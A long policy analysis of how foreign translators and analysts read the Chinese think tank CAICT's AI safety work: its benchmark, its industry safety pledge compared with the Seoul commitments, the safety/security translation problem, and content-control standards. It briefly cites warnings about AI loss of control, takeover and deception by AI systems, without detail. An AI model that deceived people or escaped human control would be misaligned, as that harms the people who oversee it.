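# How outside analysts translate and read CAICT's AI safety work

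## CAICT and the people who translate it

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a government think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which promotes and regulates industry. It studies many technologies, including artificial intelligence, and publishes reports on the risks of AI. Since April 2024 it has run the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for large AI models. It also convenes the industry body behind the AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

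Foreign readers mostly learn about this work through a few translators and analysts. Outsiders' beliefs about CAICT depend a good deal on what those people choose to translate and how they translate two awkward Chinese terms.

### What CAICT can and cannot do

The fullest English account of CAICT's position is *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It covers Chinese bodies that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. It lists CAICT among the most promising, above all for its evaluations. CAICT's experts often publish articles that set out MIIT's perspective on current issues, and they contribute to policy and legislation.

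CAICT has tested other organisations' AI products since 2018. The early work seems to have had little to do with safety. A 2021 round of "trustworthy AI" evaluations mainly covered how useful a product was, including the quality of its machine translation. A further part covered risk, but dealt largely with content. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax.

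CAICT reaches these companies through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which it leads. The alliance had more than 500 members in 2021, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. CAICT co-organises its working groups on safety governance, ethics and law, and the two collaborate so often that Elmgren and Guest discuss them together. Singer thinks the alliance's work tends to foreshadow regulation (*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025). In 2019 and 2020, AIIA groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry pledge, and Singer traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to them. CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that China put forward in early 2025 as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes, according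 to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025).

This gives CAICT influence over what rules may one day require, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet censor and lead AI regulator, has the power to keep a model off the market. Companies need a CAC review before they can offer generative AI to the public, and Elmgren and Guest judge that if China ever blocked a model over safety, the CAC would probably do it. CAICT's *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* describes the same system, in which companies whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment. By November 2023 the CAC had issued 100 filing numbers for generative AI algorithms.

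CAICT invites companies to take part in its own tests. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies register their models for the 2026 round, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. Companies take part largely for commercial reasons, and CAICT cannot withdraw a model that does badly.

### Who has translated what

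Four projects have produced most of the English translations of CAICT's AI writing. DigiChina, at Stanford University, published an early one, *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translates whole documents, and CSET (2023) lists three CAICT white papers among its most noteworthy translations on the Chinese AI industry. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates for his newsletter ChinAI. He covered the benchmark in *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) and has more recently covered CAICT's long reports, as in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington translated a CAICT white paper on AI-generated content for its Interpret: China series and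 published it with commentary by Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024).

| CAICT document | English version | How much |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security White Paper (2018) | DigiChina, February 2019 | Excerpts |
| White Paper on Trustworthy AI (July 2021) | CSET, August 2021 | All |
| AI White Paper (April 2022) | CSET, June 2022 | All |
| White Paper on AI Framework Development (February 2022) | CSET, June 2023 | All |
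| Blue Paper on large model governance (November 2023) | ChinAI, December 2023 | Chapters 5 and 6 |
| AI Safety Benchmark, first results (April 2024) | Ding, April 2024 | Results and details of the questions |
| AI safety/security governance report (2025) | ChinAI, early 2026 | First half of a slide version |
| AI safety/security research report (November 2025) | ChinAI, early 2026 | About half |

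The papers translated in full are the older ones, from before CAICT wrote much about the most capable models. CAICT wrote the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) with a think tank belonging to the e-commerce company JD. Its recommendations include privacy techniques, commercial AI insurance, and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with very broad abilities. The *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* surveys the whole field and lists "trustworthiness and safety" as one of three directions for development, alongside innovation and engineering. The paper on AI frameworks covers software toolkits such as Google's TensorFlow and their Chinese rivals.

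CSET does not seem to have translated a CAICT safety report since. Its later list of highlights, *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), has five documents, all state standards or guidelines. In May 2026 CSET finished translating another standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the State Administration for Market Regulation's final national standard on generative AI services. Neither of CSET's lists is complete, so a minor CAICT translation could be missing from them. Still, the shift from CAICT's reports to state standards is clear enough. CSET reads the standards as a response to the leadership's worry that AI tools will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Someone who followed Chinese AI safety only through CSET would learn a lot about content control and very little about what CAICT has written on frontier AI risk, the risk of very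 severe harm from the most capable systems.

ChinAI fills much of that gap. Ding proposes articles to his readers and translates the one they vote for. Readers voted "overwhelmingly in favor" of the 2025 governance report, according to ChinAI, although Ding had hoped for a piece about people who resist AI. The votes reflect what subscribers to an English newsletter about Chinese AI find interesting, which may not be what matters most in Beijing.

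Length also limits what gets translated. CAICT's reports are long and Ding works to a roughly weekly schedule, so he often translates part of a report and asks for help with the rest. He translated the Blue Paper's chapters on governance tools and policy suggestions. The English version therefore covers algorithm filing, model assessments, watermarks and "agile" governance that leaves room for innovation, but omits the earlier discussion of what could go wrong with large models.

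Partial reading has also led to at least one mistake, which Ding himself corrected. In mid-2025, in *Abandoned?*, he found that only CAICT's benchmark, of three Chinese safety benchmarks he checked, was regularly updated. But he thought its scope was shrinking, because the latest round covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). He repeated the point when he translated the governance report, and for some months his English readers had reason to think that CAICT was losing interest. Then, in the November 2025 research report, he found detailed tests of coding models that he had missed, and he withdrew the claim in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

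### Readers who also take part

Concordia AI mostly summarises and interprets. It describes itself in *AI Safety in China #1* as an independent, Beijing-based social enterprise that advises on AI safety and supports safety communities in China. Its newsletter focuses on extreme risks. It covered the Blue Paper in December 2023, two days after Ding did, and a CAICT white paper on global digital governance the following month.

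The newsletter usually summarizes a document and then discusses its implications in a separate paragraph, which can add context that a translation would not. In *AI Safety in China #24*, Concordia called it surprising that CAICT had left chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks out of the November 2025 report, since CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them in public. A reader who followed only CAICT's publications would have missed this discrepancy.

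In March 2024 Concordia and CAICT jointly called for examples of good practice in frontier AI safety, working through AIIA's safety governance committee. Elmgren and Guest say the project covers model evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection of model weights, reporting of vulnerabilities, monitoring for misuse, and what translates as "responsible extension plans". They take this last item to mean policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which a developer commits in advance to safeguards at given levels of risk. If they are right, a Western idea entered a CAICT project that Concordia, one of CAICT's main interpreters, was helping to run. Concordia has therefore worked to encourage the same interest in frontier safety that it reports at CAICT, though this doesn't make its summaries wrong.

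The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, analyses policy and uses CAICT as one piece of evidence among several. Its work overlaps with that of the other readers. Carnegie fellow Singer wrote a study of CnAISDA with Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). Elmgren and Guest's earlier IAPS survey had started from Concordia's publications, a series by Carnegie's Matt Sheehan and a chapter of a book on Chinese tech regulation, before they ran their own searches in Chinese. Ding cited the IAPS finding about CAICT and used a Concordia newsletter for background on the benchmark. So when two of these readers agree about CAICT, it is worth checking whether one relied on the other.

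### Safety, security and control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", and CAICT uses it in many of its titles. An English reader who sees the title of its 2018 white paper translated as "Artificial Intelligence Safety White Paper" will expect accidents, unreliable systems and perhaps machines that escape human control. DigiChina translated it as "Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper", which will lead the same reader to expect hackers, spies and the interests of the state.

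Either reader would find support in the paper, and no single English word fits all of it. In DigiChina's excerpts, CAICT begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the 2017 Asilomar Principles for AI, and recommends making AI more consistent with human values. It also lists censorship and "public opinion monitoring" among the useful security applications of AI.

Translators differ on when to use "safety" and when to use "security". CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, a translation of a white paper from another MIIT institute, uses "security" wherever the choice was debatable, according to the translator's note. Ding writes "safety/security", and Concordia generally writes "safety". Ding used both words for CAICT's 2025 governance report, while Taibo (2026), a Chinese site with an English edition, called it a report on "Security Governance".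 Chinese official usage also varies. The Communist Party's own English version of a major policy decision in July 2024 used "safety", where translations of some earlier documents had used "security", as Concordia AI noted in *AI Safety in China*. The English text of the company pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), uses only "safety" in its title but "safety and security" in four of its six commitments.

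Some Western researchers believe that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that view. A translator who always writes "safety" makes convergence look further along than it may be, while one who always writes "security" hides whatever convergence there is.

"Controllable" is similarly ambiguous. For years senior Party leaders have called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) points out that the context suggested national security and sovereign control over the technology more than AI systems' technical safety.

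CAICT's older papers partly support his reading. The 2018 paper uses "controllable ecology" as a heading for strengthening weak points in China's AI industry, and calls for "secure and controllable" development of sensors, chips and basic algorithms so that China can escape a "stranglehold" on its foundations. The trustworthy AI paper is more mixed. Its preface quotes Xi Jinping using the leaders' phrase, but soon after, "controllable" appears in a list with "transparent" and "explainable", where it seems to describe a property of the system itself.

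A CAICT warning about loss of control could be a warning about dependence on American chips. Elmgren and Guest, citing Sheehan, considered this possibility for the Blue Paper and checked page 6 of the Chinese text to settle it. There the Blue Paper says that many AI researchers warn that powerful models, if not properly controlled, "could surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth", with catastrophic results. That warning cannot be about which country owns the technology. Elmgren and Guest conclude that human control over AI systems is at least one of the meanings CAICT intended. They add that CAICT links the danger to the technical problem of predicting what a system will be able to do once it has been trained.

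This conclusion is careful but limited. CAICT attributes the warning to other researchers, so the sentence shows what "control" means but not how seriously CAICT takes the danger. A reader of ChinAI's translation could not have reached this conclusion, because page 6 is outside the chapters Ding translated. Those chapters mention "uncontrollability" once, alongside misuse, and don't explain it.

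## The case that CAICT takes frontier risk seriously

Analysts who take CAICT's concern about frontier AI seriously can point to an attributed warning in the Blue Paper, several similar warnings, a working test programme and a safety pledge that most of China's leading AI developers signed. The Blue Paper warning alone would be weak evidence. These analysts differ in how much they infer from all this, and much of what they say is about China's AI experts in general.

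Concordia AI, which has worked with CAICT, makes the strongest claim about CAICT itself. When CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned about AI and weapons in July 2025, Concordia AI concluded in its *Special Edition* (2025) that "key actors" in Chinese AI safety were taking such risks seriously. Elmgren and Guest of IAPS are more guarded, writing in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* that some of CAICT's tests "might indicate concern" about loss of control. Scott Singer of Carnegie argues mainly that Chinese and Western companies' promises are becoming more alike, and that CAICT's backing gives the Chinese promises weight.

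In 2025 the three wrote together about CnAISDA and described "authentic concern" about frontier risks among a small group of policy thinkers. The four people Singer and colleagues profile are the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the former diplomat Fu Ying and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None of them works at CAICT. Their sincerity is some evidence about the people CAICT associates with, but the case for CAICT has to rest on its own record.

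### Warnings from 2021 to 2025

The earliest evidence is the 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI, in which CAICT and its co-author advised caution about research on artificial general intelligence. They wrote this more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so they were not reacting to the public alarm that followed it. However, the advice was only one brief recommendation among several.

CAICT and its alliance said more in 2023. That October, AIIA announced a "Deep Alignment" project, involving CAICT, to align general-purpose AI with human values. The project was supposed to produce a practical guide, databases and testing tools, but Elmgren and Guest could find no results a year later. The Blue Paper, with its passage on losing control, followed in November. In December, CAICT published a white paper on global digital governance that briefly mentions concerns about an "extinction risk" from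 AI.

The most interesting document is a mid-2024 report on Fangsheng, the platform on which CAICT evaluates AI models for capability, practical usefulness and safety. In explaining one of the platform's four main purposes, helping regulators, CAICT called the hidden safety risks of AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, on the danger of AI "taking over" humanity. CAICT was therefore using the fear of a takeover to justify its own work. Because it did so in a technical report written in Chinese, the warning is harder to dismiss as something said to please foreigners. Even so, CAICT was again citing somebody else's warning, which takes little commitment.

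Yu spoke in CnAISDA's session on development and safety at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Yu called AI's rapid progress a "double-edged sword" and warned that people could misuse advanced systems in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domains. Concordia AI thought the remarks were significant because CAICT evaluates models, advises on policy and helps to set standards.

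This time the head of CAICT gave the warning directly. But Yu was speaking at an international event where the subject was a natural one to raise, alongside Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent scientist who warns of extreme risks. Four months later, CAICT left CBRN risks out of its main safety report. This evidence suggests that CAICT's leadership knows about the danger and will discuss it in public, but had not yet made it a priority in CAICT's own research.

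### Why IAPS recommended CAICT

When Elmgren and Guest published their survey in October 2024, China had no official counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes, so it was unclear which Chinese body those institutes should work with. Elmgren and Guest looked for government-linked organisations that did similar work in technical research and evaluations, standards, or international cooperation, and listed the five they considered most promising. CAICT was active in all three areas, as were the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The survey recommended approaching CAICT about evaluations in particular.

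The main reason to think CAICT took frontier risk seriously was that it already ran tests that companies used. A laboratory it manages tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies in 2021 alone. CAICT also had direct contact with developers through AIIA. Some of its safety questions, such as those on "anti-human" outputs, seemed relevant to loss of control.

Elmgren and Guest acknowledged that companies had commercial motives for taking part and that CAICT's newer work on advanced systems had little to do with safety. When CAICT began testing AI agents (systems that pursue goals and use tools) in April 2024, it looked at planning, tool use and ease of use. Singer and colleagues later added that the quality of safety evaluations by CAICT and other CnAISDA members is sometimes unclear.

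The recommendation is good evidence that CAICT has the staff, methods and contacts to test for frontier risks, but weaker evidence that it wants to, because a foreign institute could learn a lot from CAICT's testers whatever their motives. The recommendation is also slightly out of date. In August 2025 IAPS added a note to its web summary, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, saying that China now had an official counterpart, CnAISDA. Foreign institutes can now approach CAICT through the CnAISDA network.

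### The pledge, clause by clause

In the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024, CAICT and AIIA asked companies to act on risk. The obvious comparison is with the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced that May. These set three outcomes for companies to achieve. Signatories also agree to publish a safety framework that explains how they will assess risks and when they might not deploy a model, according to MLex (2025).

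The table sets out the six Chinese commitments. The comparisons rely mostly on Singer.

| Commitment | What companies promise | Compared with Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk management | Name a person responsible for AI safety, set up specialist teams, define "realistic" risk baselines, and take suitable precautions with open-source models | Both call for safety structures inside the company. Seoul puts far more weight on thresholds for severe risk. |
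| II. Testing | Red-team models before each release or update, and test large models' reasoning and decisions in areas such as healthcare, finance and law | Both call for red teaming. |
| III. Data | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and protect trade secrets and privacy | The Chinese text has more detail. |
| IV. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software, run penetration tests and prepare for incidents | The Chinese text has more detail. |
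| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures, and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Similar |
| VI. Frontier research | Study bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, share the findings, and use AI to help with social problems | Similar |

Singer argues that the shared structure and sometimes identical wording are good reason to think the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge. He thinks this fits a pattern in which China often launches a domestic project in "Party-speak" before joining an international one, because an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. In October 2023, for example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it signed the declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. Singer also thinks MIIT's backing gives the promises more weight than a purely private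 pledge would have, since Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely.

The texts support the claim that the drafters borrowed from Seoul more strongly than the claim that the two pledges address the same dangers. Singer describes the red teaming in both as a way to identify severe threats, but commitment II doesn't mention severe threats. It focuses on how well large models reason and how they perform in ordinary commercial settings. A company could meet it in full without checking whether its model helps people make a pathogen.

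The biggest difference is that the Seoul companies promised to halt models that pose extreme risks, while the Chinese text has no such promise. Bengio, quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, particularly welcomed the Seoul promise. Under the Chinese text, each company sets its own baseline, and the text doesn't oblige it to stop if a model falls short. Singer acknowledges the gap and suggests an economic reason: Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies, and red lines might have looked like overregulation. Alex Colville of the China Media Project rejects the convergence claim altogether.

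Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reached a similar view to Singer's. It called the pledge the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken, but noted that the Seoul text emphasizes thresholds more.

Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments around the Paris summit in February 2025. MLex reported that two start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, did. They joined Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul. All three had also signed the Chinese pledge, which leaves 14 of its original 17 signatories outside the Seoul group. The larger ones, such as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, have signed only the Chinese pledge, which lacks the red lines in the Seoul commitments.

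### The 2025 revision

CAICT led a revision of the pledge and released it with other CnAISDA members at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. The revised version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), leaves the first five commitments essentially unchanged and adds a seventh on international cooperation, public education and training in AI skills.

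The important change is in commitment VI, where companies now promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. Concordia AI saw slightly more emphasis on frontier safety, but noted that the drafters had dropped the mention of agents and robots and had not said which frontier risks they meant. The drafters also dropped the reference to "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the 2024 English text came to mentioning loss of control. The revision therefore moves towards misuse and away from the danger Hinton had described.

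The two language versions also differ slightly. In English, the signatories recognise that self-discipline is critical to gaining "the trust of the international community". In Chinese, they refer to the trust of society (*shehui xinren*) and don't mention foreigners. Whoever prepared the English text seems to have had a foreign audience in mind. That is a reason to look at what companies did next, though it doesn't make the promises insincere.

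### What companies have done since

CAICT followed up with signatories, asking them to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and evaluation datasets. It also encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as references. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation. By July, CAICT and AIIA had a website with short summaries of 43 common practices, but Concordia found them too generic to reveal much about any one company.

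Singer, Elmgren and Guest were less positive by then. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), they wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments. Concordia's account doesn't quite match. In it, five new companies, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms firm ZTE, joined the original 17, which included DeepSeek. Perhaps the website kept the 2024 names even though DeepSeek did not sign again. Neither account shows that DeepSeek withdrew, but the best-known Chinese developer had at least not made a point of renewing its promise.

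The three authors also reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They called compliance elsewhere patchy, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) supports their account. In some cases the institute found a published framework but could not tell how far the company had put it into practice.

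The best figures for 2026 come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models had results available by launch. Seven of the nine companies had signed the 2024 pledge, counting ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business Volcano Engine.

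These numbers do not prove that companies broke their word. Many of the models may predate the pledge, and companies may have tested them privately. The pledge requires testing before release and some disclosure of risks, and a company can do both without publishing any test results. The figures do show that, for most models, outsiders have no way to check whether companies have kept commitment II. That is partly a fault in the drafting, for which CAICT shares responsibility.

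Companies' attitudes may matter as much as the wording of a pledge. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. If so, a voluntary pledge will achieve little until CAICT publishes what each company has done or regulators turn parts of the pledge into rules.

### CnAISDA and the wider policy shift

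So far, CnAISDA has mostly given CAICT's frontier work a platform rather than more resources. Its February 2025 launch document proposes thresholds that would give early warning of "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI, which is stronger language than anything in the company pledge. In July, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, publicly confirmed that the government supported CnAISDA.

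Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain started its institute with about £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and leaves any testing to members such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab. They think the government backs CnAISDA largely because it wants a place in global discussions, and they see this motive in the name, which puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

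Documents that officials write for domestic use are better evidence of the government's intentions. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework that it has revised every year since 2024. The second version, in 2025, added material on CBRN weapons and loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged that this version was aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because the first version had quickly led to domestic standards. They concluded that Beijing might be starting to give "real weight" to safety rhetoric that had been mostly symbolic, although it still cared more about development.

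TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, goes further. Its preface warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which systems speed up their own progress by improving themselves. TC260 calls for vigilance about whether the technology will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. Zheng Nanning, a senior scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI, gave much the same warning at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, 14 months before it reached an official framework. TC260 still describes promoting innovation as the first priority.

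TC260, not CAICT, wrote Framework 3.0, under the guidance of the CAC, which belongs to a different part of the government from MIIT. The preface credits unnamed specialist institutions, research institutes and companies, and CAICT may well be among them. CAICT expert Wei Kai is a vice-chair of an AI safety standards group that appears to be part of TC260, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

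The framework makes CAICT's warnings look less like a show for foreigners, because a more powerful part of the state now voices the same fear to a domestic audience. But CAICT may be following official opinion rather than leading it. Concordia AI noted that CAICT's own report had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low risk ten months before the framework.

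## The case that CAICT's safety work serves industry and censorship

Sceptics of CAICT's safety work make two claims: that its tests and pledges exist mainly to help Chinese AI companies grow, and that "safety" in China mostly means content control, so a Chinese safety test is largely a censorship test. People often treat these as one claim, but they predict different tests. A tester serving industry would measure what customers care about and avoid embarrassing companies, whereas one serving the censors would look for forbidden content, even though removing it takes companies time and money.

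The aims of serving industry and supporting censorship can conflict. In a note on the State Administration for Market Regulation's main generative AI standard, CSET says it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

### Certificates and customers

The claim that CAICT's safety work serves industry starts from its place under MIIT, but companies' reasons for taking its tests are stronger evidence. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, by Elmgren and Guest, cites several experts who said that commercial incentives matter a lot, because a company can show its score to potential customers as proof of quality. In March 2024, for instance, a Chinese technology site ran the headline "Highest Level!" when a Baidu cloud product passed CAICT's knowledge management assessment, though that assessment has little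 to do with safety.

Much of CAICT's other testing, including the 2021 "trustworthy AI" round, also looks like a service to buyers and sellers. In February 2024, a CAICT laboratory was working on a testing system for artificial general intelligence, partly to explore how industry might apply it. CAICT also has a joint centre with the Shanghai AI Lab that seems meant to promote large models. When CAICT invited companies to its 2026 safety tests, ChinAI noted that the list included AI smartphones and platforms for developing models.

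This helps explain why companies take the tests, but not what the tests measure. Carmakers advertise their crash-test ratings, but the ratings still measure what happens in a crash. A commercial motive could improve safety if customers cared about it and weak models failed the tests. The motive matters less than whether a model can do badly and whether anyone finds out when it does.

The evidence that CAICT's testing serves industry is mixed. In the first round of the AI Safety Benchmark, CAICT published scores without saying which model earned each one. Companies can't advertise anonymous scores, so commercial motives explain this benchmark less well than they explain the certificates. But anonymity also protects companies whose models did badly, as one would expect from a tester that needs their cooperation. According to ChinAI, most of the results in CAICT's November 2025 report were also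 anonymous. For 2026, CAICT promised to issue certificates and publish results, which would make good scores easier to advertise. Customers would benefit much less unless CAICT also named the models that failed.

### An alliance with an industrial purpose

AIIA's history is stronger evidence for the industrial claim. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) is a CSET study of the alliance. Four government bodies, including MIIT and the CAC, led its founding in October 2017 to help carry out the national AI development plan. The alliance has run conferences and training programmes, and the state has used it to choose which companies to support. In 2018 the company iDeepWise won the alliance's medical AI competition and received a cash prize, research subsidies and an investment from a state-backed fund, together worth about $4 million.

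The study's membership figures are weaker evidence than they look. Of 567 named members, 511 were companies, and nearly 70% of those were "diversified", meaning AI was only part of their business. The alliance includes investment firms and device makers, but Luong and Arnold also counted Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance as diversified. These are among China's main AI developers, so the high share of diversified companies doesn't show that the alliance had little reason to worry about frontier AI. The 158 companies that worked only on AI were mostly small, and only about 2% of them worked on general-purpose tools. The membership list also dates from March 2020, well before ChatGPT.

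State-owned enterprises and government members made up only 9% of AIIA's ordinary members but held nearly half of its vice-chair positions. Luong and Arnold think it reasonable to assume that the alliance's activities reflect the central government's priorities, perhaps more than companies' own where the two differ.

This supports the view that AIIA serves industrial policy, but it doesn't show that the alliance does whatever companies want. It also means AIIA's work could change when the government's priorities do. In 2017 the government wanted faster development. If it now wants companies to pay some attention to loss of control, as TC260's latest framework suggests, it can tell them through the same alliance.

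### Colville's argument about content

Alex Colville of the China Media Project made the fullest case for the claim about content in July 2025. He was responding to a statement by Singer, Sheehan and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville supports dialogue about catastrophic risks, but he thinks Chinese and Western developers use the same words for different things.

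His main evidence is a group of national standards for generative AI, which he dates to March 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the final texts on 25 April, and they took effect that November. The main standard lists 31 risks, with violations of "socialist core values" at the top. That heading covers subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, as well as violence and pornography. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks.

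Two companion standards apply similar rules to training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) requires developers to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and to combine any foreign data with a reasonable share of domestic data. The agency's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) recommends that at least 3% of labelled examples teach a model to respond safely.

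Colville also found sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies had helped write. The questions show how broadly a tester could interpret the headings. Advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and a public artwork can count as terrorism or extremism.

Colville connects the standards to the AI Safety Commitments. Work on the standards began by February 2024 at the latest, so the companies that signed the pledge that December knew what standards were coming. Ten of the 17 signatories had input into the standards, and both the pledge and the standards call for red teaming. He infers that the signatories probably understood "AI safety and security" much as the Party does, with political security first.

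Finally, Colville asked three chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's R1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 named none and said that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but also promoted government initiatives and mentioned national unity. When he asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model denied there was any such process.

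Although this test was very small and Qwen3 was a partial exception, it is still good evidence that content rules affect what the models say. Colville reached R1 through an outside provider, so its answer probably came from the model itself rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website. But the answers don't show whether these companies also test for dangerous capabilities, since a model can repeat the official position on Taiwan and still refuse to help someone make a pathogen.

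Colville argues that content control bears on AI safety, because some Western safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion among the catastrophic risks. On that view, a test that rewards a model for following the Party's line increases one of those risks.

### How political are the standards?

CSET reads the standards much as Colville does. In its summary of the State Administration for Market Regulation's draft on data labelling, CSET notes that the definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. But the definition also covers physical safety and disinformation. CSET (2025) points out that regulators in many countries worry about some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information.

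The main standard's minimum requirements give a rough idea of its priorities. Developers use the keywords to filter data and the questions to test outputs.

| Type of risk | Number of risks | Minimum keywords for each | Minimum test questions for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | None set | 20 |
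| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | None set | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services | 2 | None set | 20 |

Core values come first in the list and need the most keywords, but the question bank must have more questions in total on discrimination (at least 450) than on core values (at least 400). The labelling standard's examples of unsafe requests are about pirated software and a perpetual motion machine. Colville is right that the standards build in political control, but they also cover a lot of ordinary consumer protection.

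To meet the standard, developers need at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A model that refuses every awkward question would therefore fail. This may be why Colville received official reassurance about Uyghur culture instead of a refusal.

The best evidence for his view may be that none of the 31 risks is about weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, which he doesn't mention. Elmgren and Guest found that an early draft of the technical document behind the standard mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. When TC260 began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft left those risks out.

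### The missing link to CAICT

CAICT did not write these standards, which is the main problem with Colville's argument as a reading of CAICT. Colville attributes them to the CAC. TC260 proposed and managed all three, and CAICT is not listed as a drafting organisation for any of them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) likewise puts content under the CAC and industrial policy under MIIT. To draw conclusions about the pledge from the standards, Colville must also assume that CAICT and the signatories mean the same thing by "safety" as the people who wrote the standards.

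The overlap between drafters and signatories doesn't prove this. Companies have good reason to help draft content rules they will have to obey, and they can still sign a pledge about other dangers. Zhipu isn't listed as a drafter of any of the three standards, yet its model gave the bluntest answer about Taiwan. The need to pass the CAC's review is enough to explain that answer.

Colville also notes that two scientists who contributed to the standards had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He takes this as a sign that the standards reflect mainstream Chinese thinking, but it could equally show that the same experts work on both content and frontier risk. CAICT also referred signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, which suggests it wanted them to think about more than political speech.

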